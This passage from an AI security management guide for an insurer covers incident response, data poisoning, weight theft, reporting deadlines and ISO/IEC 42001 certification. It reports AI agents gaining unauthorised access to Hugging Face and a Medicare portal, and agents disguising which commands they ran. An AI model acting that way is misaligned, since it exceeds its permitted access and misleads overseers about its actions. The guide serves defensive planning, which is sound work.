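Recovery was incomplete too. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. After an intrusion, the insurer has to replace every key the intruder could have read, even if it has already rebuilt the machine.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a good rule because uncertainty let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is less convincing, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight and METR did not check it.

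The Hugging Face intrusion shows why incident response needs to cover weekends. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates it from 9 to 13 July and places the last action after the security team cut network access. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

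#### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

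The incident caused little harm but involved long delays. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the access. It emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

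These delays need different remedies. OpenAI found the access while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face breach, so better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days. Monitoring would not have shortened the next 29 days, when OpenAI needed a deadline and a named person responsible for telling the victim. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems had also failed to detect the access (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

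The insurer could be on either side of such an incident. If its agent enters someone else's system, the insurer should phone a named contact and ask for confirmation rather than rely on email. It should also forward its security inbox to whoever is on call, including at weekends.

### Who can stop the system, and what to keep

The claims manager on duty can switch off automatic payments, and the engineer on call can disconnect the assistant or stop a training run. Neither needs permission, and each has a deputy. Pausing automatic payments adds only about 75 minutes of staff work a day, because about 15 claims qualify and each takes five minutes to handle by hand. The manager should therefore switch payments off first and investigate afterwards. Disconnecting the whole assistant affects 2,000 conversations a day, so the insurer applies OpenAI's 30-minute rule to that decision.

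The switch must revoke the agent's tokens and keys in the systems that accept them, because the model may ignore an instruction to stop.

Before anyone restarts or erases a machine, an engineer copies its memory and logs, saves the exact weights, system prompt, settings and retrieval store, and records a hash of each copy. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An insurer that has deleted the model or the batch can't give them this access.

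Agents must not be able to alter the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. The insurer's payment software should therefore keep its own log, which investigators can compare with the assistant's.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. The insurer should test such a model in advance or hire a forensic firm that has one. Analysing the events in-house also avoids sharing claimants' medical details with another supplier.

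### Response steps for three kinds of incident

#### An agent acting outside its authority

1. Switch off the agent's tools and revoke its tokens, whether or not an attacker seems to be involved.
2. Save the evidence and trace every action under the agent's identity, including other conversations that used the same document.
3. On the same day, tell anyone outside the company whose money or systems the agent touched.
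4. Replace every key the agent could read, and remove any accounts or files it created.
5. Reproduce the behaviour on an isolated copy. Restart only after a fix stops it there, with two people's approval and a limit of five automatic payments a day for the first week.

#### Suspected poisoning

1. Stop the next retraining, and have people check every claim above €1,000 instead of €3,000.
2. Save the batches, label changes and provenance records.
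3. Look for other records with the same garage, doctor, broker, bank account or labeller.
4. Restore a classifier from before the first suspect record.
5. Review the claims that the suspect versions passed, then retrain without the suspect records.

If a poisoned passage is in the retrieval store, staff can remove it and restore the previous version of the document. They then use the log to find every claimant whose answer relied on the passage.

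#### Stolen weights

1. Close the route and revoke the account, but keep its records.
2. Use the byte counts in the log to estimate which files left.
3. Assume that the thief can recover memorised claims, and start the clock for reporting a data breach.
4. If the classifier is among the stolen files, retrain it with different inputs and thresholds, because the thief can now test false claims in private.
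5. Inform the police, and ask websites to remove any public copies.

The last step may limit the spread of the weights, but it can't undo the theft. The thief can run the weights on their own computer without contacting the insurer, so the insurer can't switch them off. A court can order someone to delete a copy, but nobody can prove that no other copies exist.

Even a model's owner can lose track of its copies. OpenAI's staff had reported all workloads from the internal model family shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

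### Finding a clean version

Last month's classifier may not be clean. Suppose the insurer discovers in October that a garage has been submitting poisoned claims since July. If engineers train each month's classifier only on that month's batch, a version is affected only if its batch contains the garage's claims. If they train each one on the past 12 months of claims, or continue training from July's weights, every version since July is suspect.

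To show that June's version is clean, the head of data science needs:

- a hash of the stored file that matches the signed record from its release;
- a training record that lists every batch and any earlier model behind it, with no claims from the suspect sources;
- test results in which the suspected trigger, added to known frauds, doesn't lower their scores.

This evidence rules out the attack the insurer found, though an unknown backdoor could still be present. The insurer also needs to have kept the old version. Slow poisoning is a good reason to extend the disposal dates so that six monthly versions are always available. June's classifier won't recognise newer kinds of fraud, so it should run only until a clean replacement passes the usual test of catching 170 frauds out of 200.

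Retraining is necessary when the harmful influence is in the weights. For the assistant, this means starting again from the base model with cleaned claims, or choosing another base model if the original has a backdoor. After a prompt injection that changed no stored data, the assistant needs better limits on what it can do but does not need retraining.

#### Why unlearning isn't a dependable repair

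Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without fully retraining it. It would speed up recovery from data poisoning and help with requests to delete personal data. But most methods for large models adjust the weights until the model's outputs no longer show what it learned from those records, and the information may still be in the weights.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that language models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget after unlearning with methods designed to keep the models useful. When they compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Also in 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning against several kinds of poisoning and found that existing methods failed to remove the effects, even with a large amount of computation.

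The insurer can retrain its small classifier every month, so it has little reason to take this risk. Unlearning also doesn't affect copies a thief already has.

### Whom to tell, and by when

Several reporting duties can apply to one incident. The table gives the main ones as of late 2026.

| Organisation | What it must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that decides how personal data are used (GDPR) | Data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | To the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware; to the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
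| Supplier that processes personal data for a customer (GDPR) | Data breaches, to that customer | Without undue delay |
| Most EU insurers, banks and other financial firms (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | Major technology incidents, to the financial supervisor | Four hours after classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
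| Operators of essential or important services, such as cloud providers and hospitals (EU NIS2 Directive) | Significant security incidents | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| Providers of high-risk AI systems (EU AI Act, Article 73) | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
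| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (EU AI Act, Article 55) | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice gives two to 15 days, and five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights |
| Developers of frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (California's SB 53) | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

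The insurer's shortest deadline comes from financial regulation, so its plan must name someone who can classify an incident at night. The insurer can send an incomplete early notice and add details later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so the insurer should check the deadline at each review.

Under SB 53, stolen weights don't count as a critical safety incident unless the theft results in death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would not clearly qualify either.

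Australia has no specific duty to report AI incidents yet. After the Medicare incident, its government accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The published review sets no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Even a 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email.

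The insurer also needs a plan for telling its own users about incidents, as control A.8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first public notice about Hugging Face, so readers can see when its account changed. The insurer can do the same, which would let it warn claimants before it has a complete explanation.

### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them new information. The insurer holds one every year with six people for three hours, which costs €1,440 at €80 per person per hour. An observer records the decisions.

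| Scenario time | New information | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | The claims system has refused 40 requests from the assistant for files its tokens don't cover. An engineer thinks a test is running | The duty manager switches off payments by 18:10; the engineer on call disconnects the assistant by 18:30 unless someone proves it is a test |
| Friday 19:00 | A colleague offers to restart the server | Someone refuses until the memory and logs are safe |
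| Friday 21:00 | Twelve earlier requests succeeded and exposed medical details | The team identifies the customers, classifies the incident by 22:00, and gives Monday 21:00 as the GDPR deadline |
| Saturday 10:00 | The assistant could read a key it shouldn't have had | By noon, the team lists every system that accepts the key and assigns someone to replace it in each |
| Saturday 14:00 | Someone used the key to change training labels, and the head of data science is unreachable | Within an hour, the deputy produces the hash and batch list of a clean classifier |
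| Monday 09:00 | Management wants the assistant back before customers start calling | Two people check the written restart conditions and refuse if any is unmet |

The team fails the whole exercise if payments stay on after 18:10 or if it loses evidence, because it couldn't correct either mistake later. For any other missed criterion, the team assigns an owner and a repair date, then repeats that part of the exercise within three months.

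Twice a year, engineers should switch off payments on a test copy of the system and restore an old classifier from storage, because discussing these steps doesn't prove that they work. The test passes if payments stop within one minute and the restored classifier gives the same scores on the fixed test claims as it did before.

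## Documenting the plan for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

An auditor judges the insurer's security from records, such as the log of a refused payment or the observer's notes from a tabletop exercise. The insurer therefore needs a table that links each threat to a measure, an owner and evidence that the auditor can inspect.

### From threats to controls

"Loose" marks an ISO/IEC 42001 control that relates to the subject but wouldn't lead anyone to the measure. The ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers follow the 2022 edition and differ from those in templates based on the 2013 edition.

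| Threat | Measure | Nearest ISO/IEC 42001 control | Added ISO/IEC 27001 controls | Owner | Evidence | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | At most 10 claims per source in 12 months; signed batches | A.7.5, data provenance | 5.3, segregation of duties; 8.24, cryptography | Head of data science | List of each batch's largest sources; log of a training run that stopped because of one altered label | 14 January 2027 |
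| Poisoned retrieval store | Few editors; a second person approves each change | A.7.2, data management (loose) | 8.3, information access restriction; 8.32, change management | Head of claims | Change history with both names | 14 January 2027 |
| Compromised supplier component | Six acceptance steps; exact versions and hashes | A.10.3, suppliers | 5.21, technology supply chain; 8.19, software installation | Head of IT | Signed approvals; log of a build that rejected a wrong hash | 11 March 2027 |
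| Weight theft | No downloads; two people approve exports; limit on outgoing data | A.4.4, tooling resources (loose) | 5.15, access control; 8.2, privileged access rights; 8.12, data leakage prevention | Head of data science | Quarterly access review; log of a refused export | 11 March 2027 |
| Model extraction | 30 questions a day per policyholder; no scores | A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring (loose) | 8.16, monitoring; 8.26, application security requirements | Head of claims | Log of a 31st question going to a member of staff | 14 January 2027 |
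| Leak of claimants' data | Permission check before each search; 300 marker sentences | A.7.2, data management (loose) | 5.18, access rights; 5.34, privacy; 8.3, information access restriction | Head of claims | Results of the marker test and of the test with two invented claimants | 14 January 2027 |
| Prompt injection | 20 automatic payments, then a staff review; no internet access for the models | A.9.3, objectives for responsible use (loose) | 8.3, information access restriction; 8.22, segregation of networks; 8.27, secure architecture | Head of claims | 21 test claims, the last of them on hold | 10 December 2026 |
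| Incidents | Duty manager can stop payments; agents can't alter logs | A.6.2.8, event logs; A.8.4, communicating incidents | 5.24, incident planning; 5.28, collection of evidence; 8.15, logging | Head of IT | Exercise notes; record of payments stopping within a minute | 10 December 2026 |

Five of the eight rows have only a loose counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, and four of those five rely on added access controls. NIST's comparison of its AI Risk Management Framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with this. For the task of evaluating an AI system's security and resilience, it lists seven passages of the standard, on subjects such as roles, design documents and data management, but none that covers access control.

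Access control matters most because the other measures depend on it. Someone with a shared administrator password could relabel claims, edit handling guides, copy the weights and raise the payment cap. The insurer should therefore finish the access controls first, even though payment fraud has the earliest test date.

An ISO/IEC 27001 control number doesn't fully describe a measure either. Neither standard's annex calls for a limit on claims from one garage or a cap of 20 automatic payments. The insurer lists both as its own controls and uses the ISO/IEC 27001 numbers to show which general control each supports.

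The two standards also use some of the same control numbers. In ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.3 gives outsiders a way to report harm, while in ISO/IEC 27001 the control often written as A.8.3 restricts access to information. If an entry says only "A.8.3", an engineer could add a complaints form, mark the control as done, and leave the model weights open to every employee. Each entry should therefore name its standard.

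### Three entries in the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 27001 also requires a statement of applicability, which must record whether each necessary control is in place. The insurer records this for every control so that one document serves both standards.

| Control | Sound entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.7.5, data provenance | Included for both systems, to treat poisoned retraining. Staff record the policy number, bank account, garage or doctor, date and labeller for each training claim. Status: complete for monthly batches; 9,000 of the 40,000 past claims still lack a record, due 28 February 2027 | Included. Data provenance is important to us. Implemented |
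| ISO/IEC 42001, A.7.2, data management for development | Excluded for the planned translation service only. The insurer neither trains nor fine-tunes that model. The register contains no risk that needs this control there, and no law or contract requires it. A.10.3 covers checks on the supplier. Reconsider before any fine-tuning | Not applicable. The supplier handles this |
| ISO/IEC 27001, 8.3, information access restriction | Added for model weights, to treat weight theft and leaks of claimants' data. Only the training job can write weights, and only the service running a model can read them. Two people approve any export. Status: in operation, with a quarterly access review | Access control: see IT security policy |

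The weak entry for data provenance lists no risk and is untrue. An auditor who picks 20 past claims at random should expect to find four or five without a record, and may then doubt every other "implemented" in the document. The sound entry records the same gap with a date for closing it, so the auditor can treat the gap as unfinished work instead of a false statement.

An auditor would object that "Not applicable" removes the control from the insurer's whole AI management system, including the classifier the insurer retrains every month. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows an organisation to justify exclusions for specific AI systems, as the sound entry does. Its examples of acceptable reasons include a risk assessment that shows no need for the control and the absence of any external requirement for it, but not a lack of time or money.

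Some exclusions achieve nothing. If the insurer excluded A.5.5, on impacts on society, clause 6.1.4 would still require it to assess those impacts.

The reference to an IT security policy may be accurate and still not satisfy the auditor, who can open the policy, find rules for laptops and email, and ask who can read the weight files today. If nobody can produce a list of those people, the insurer has documented the control but can't show that it operates. The insurer can avoid this by linking the entry to an access list that the cloud system generates on request.

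### One management system or two

An integrated management system uses the same processes for document control, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action under both standards, while separate systems have their own versions of each.

| | Already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| One integrated system | Extend the existing scope, risk register and audits; add impact assessments and the AI controls | A larger first project, but engineers set up access control and incident handling once |
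| Two separate systems | Faster to start if another department runs AI; risk of conflicting rules for the same server | An earlier ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with a temptation to postpone the security controls |

Suppose each separate system takes 20 working days a year to maintain: six for internal audits, two for the management review and 12 for documents. Two systems then take 40 days. If an integrated system takes 28, the saving at eight hours a day and €80 an hour is:

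(40 − 28) × 8 × €80 = €7,680 a year

An insurer already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 should usually integrate its ISO/IEC 42001 management system with the existing one. It should first check whether the existing scope covers the rented machines that train its models, and whether the existing risk criteria cover harm to people outside the company. Once the systems are integrated, one skipped internal audit can put both certificates at risk. Separate systems make more sense if a subsidiary with its own management runs the AI.

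An insurer without ISO/IEC 27001 certification could delay urgent work by building everything at once. It can start with one management system and one risk register, add the ISO/IEC 27001 controls from the table, and seek the second certificate later. If it can afford only one certificate at first, ISO/IEC 27001 would probably improve its security more, provided the scope includes the AI systems, but a customer's contract may require ISO/IEC 42001.

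### How certification works

A certification body audits an organisation and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may visit in advance to check the scope and the client's readiness, but can't shorten the certification audit because of the visit. During the audit, it may point out room for improvement but can't recommend a specific solution. The insurer therefore needs one firm to help write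 its plan and another to certify it.

The standard also sets requirements for the auditors. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces them. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the technical knowledge of the client's systems can be spread across the team. Together, the auditors must know all the controls in Annex A and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. Examples of technical areas include fraud detection and natural language processing, so the insurer can ask which auditor covers each. It should also ask who has experience of access control, because so much of its plan depends on it.

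#### Checking the certifier

ANAB, an American accreditation body, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. UKAS, its British counterpart, has completed a pilot programme and is accepting applications. BSI (2026), a British certification body, announced in March that ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA had accredited it.

Some early certificates predate the published version of ISO/IEC 42006. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while the standard was still a draft, and later began moving the firm to the published version. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns against cheap certificates from firms without accreditation. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a buyer can check whether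 a certifier is accredited in the accreditation body's register.

#### The audit stages

ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the documents, check the scope and decide whether the organisation is ready. By then, the insurer should have completed an internal audit and a management review, or have them well under way. In stage 2, auditors interview staff, inspect records and judge whether the management system works in practice. Someone who didn't take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

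Suppose that in stage 2 an auditor picks the April batch of training claims and finds 14 from one garage, although the limit is 10 in any 12 months. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. Deleting four claims and retraining the model corrects the batch but not the cause. The insurer finds that the garage's name was spelled two ways, so the software counted it as two sources. Under clause 10.2, the insurer has to consider whether similar errors exist elsewhere, fix the cause if necessary and check that the fix works. It therefore starts identifying garages by business registration number and recounts every batch still in use.

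A certificate normally lasts three years, and auditors carry out a recertification audit before it expires. Between full audits, they make a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the certification decision. Each surveillance visit covers only part of the management system, and the insurer produces 12 new classifiers a year, so it can't rely on an annual visit to find a bad one.

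### How a narrow scope hides the risky system

Clause 4.3 lets an organisation set the boundaries of its AI management system, and the certificate applies only within them. The insurer could write either of these scope statements:

- **Narrow:** "Development and operation of the fraud classifier at head office."
- **Complete:** "Development, operation and use of AI for claims handling and fraud detection, including the claims assistant, the fraud classifier, their data and pipelines, and the cloud services that run them."

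The narrow scope statement leaves out the claims assistant, which reads strangers' documents and pays out money. The five risks in the register now have a combined expected loss of €63,000 a year, including €9,000 from payment fraud and €30,000 from leaks of claimants' data. The narrow scope excludes all the payment fraud and much of the leak risk, but the insurer could still truthfully advertise that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

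A company may have a good reason, such as limited staff, to begin with one system. But clause 4.3 requires it to consider its own circumstances and the requirements of interested parties when setting the scope, so an auditor can ask why the assistant was left out. A customer should compare the scope on the certificate with the product it is buying and ask for the statement of applicability, which usually contains more detail.

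### What a certificate proves

An accredited certificate is evidence that, when the auditors visited, the organisation had a working process within the stated scope for assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, choosing controls and following up failures. This is useful to a customer because an organisation without such a process may not notice when a control stops working.

Sartoretto explains that ISO/IEC 42001 assesses policy, roles and risk controls rather than a single tool. The certificate therefore doesn't show that the system can resist a particular attack. An auditor can confirm that the insurer tested its classifier for suspicious phrases, but the classifier may still contain a backdoor whose trigger nobody tried.

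Auditors also work from samples. Suppose staff made 240 changes to the retrieval store in a year and skipped the second approval for 12 of them. An auditor who inspects ten changes at random has about a 59% chance of finding none of the 12. Sampling is acceptable for judging whether a process generally works, but it can miss the one unapproved change that an attacker needs.

A buyer who wants evidence about a product has to ask for test results. ISO notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can support a separate product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, which avoids repeating some checks. Sartoretto reports from the Canadian pilot that, in higher-risk settings, the standard needs additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, like those for food safety. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to look for gaps in a provider's audit report that affect their own use, and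 to follow up critical findings. The insurer would look for evidence about its translation supplier's storage of invoices before reading anything about fairness.

#### Does certification reduce incidents?

No settled figure appears to exist for how much ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduces security incidents. Simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because companies that seek certification may already spend more on security, which would make certification look effective, and may also detect and record more incidents, which would make it look harmful. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after certification and count incidents the same way in all of them.

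Evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 is even harder to find because the standard dates from December 2023. Sartoretto's account of the Canadian pilot describes changes to requirements, guidance and assessor training, but gives no incident figures. No published study seems to show that certified organisations have fewer AI security incidents.

Such a study would also have to be large. If 5% of uncertified companies had a serious AI incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers comparing 100 companies in each group would expect about five incidents among the uncertified companies and two or three among the certified ones. Chance could easily produce that difference. Researchers would need about 900 companies in each group for an 80% probability of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

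The insurer therefore doesn't treat its certificate as a reason to reduce any probability in its register. It bases reductions on the effect of each measure, such as the second approval for exports. It pays for certification to meet customers' requirements and to have outsiders check its work.

### A European standard, but no presumption of conformity

On 13 March 2026, CEN approved the unchanged text of ISO (2023) as the European standard EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

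Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard does not by itself give certified companies a presumption that they comply with the EU AI Act. As with prEN 18282, the European Commission would first have to cite the standard in the Official Journal. The foreword to the European edition doesn't mention the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses how an organisation manages AI, whereas Article 15(5) of the Act sets security requirements for each high-risk system.

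The certificate and its records can still help a provider document its work. But if a supplier offers EN ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with the Act, the insurer should ask for the Official Journal reference and the list of requirements the standard covers.

### Ten questions for judging a plan

These questions apply to any organisation's security management plan. A reader should ask to see the evidence, because it is easy to give a confident answer in a meeting without any.

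| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the scope include the AI system that could do the most harm? | The scope statement, next to a list of all AI systems and what each can read, change or pay |
| 2. Where can outsiders supply data or files? | A data-flow drawing that matches recent network records |
| 3. Who can read or export the weights today? | A list generated by the storage system during the meeting, with a reason for each name |
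| 4. Would anyone notice a changed training record? | The log of a test in which one altered label stopped the training run |
| 5. How did the newest outside model or package get approval? | Its exact version, hash, test results and a signature dated before deployment |
| 6. Can one customer obtain another's data? | A test with two accounts, including the passages that the search sent to the model |
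| 7. What limits the damage if the model obeys an attacker? | A record of other software refusing an action that the model requested |
| 8. Who can stop the system at three on a Sunday morning? | A timed exercise outside office hours, with the name of the person who stopped it |
| 9. Can staff restore a model that they have reason to trust? | A completed restoration, with the model's hash, training batches and test scores |
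| 10. Which remaining risks exceed the organisation's own limit, and who accepted them? | Signed exceptions that state the possible loss, the reason and the next review date |
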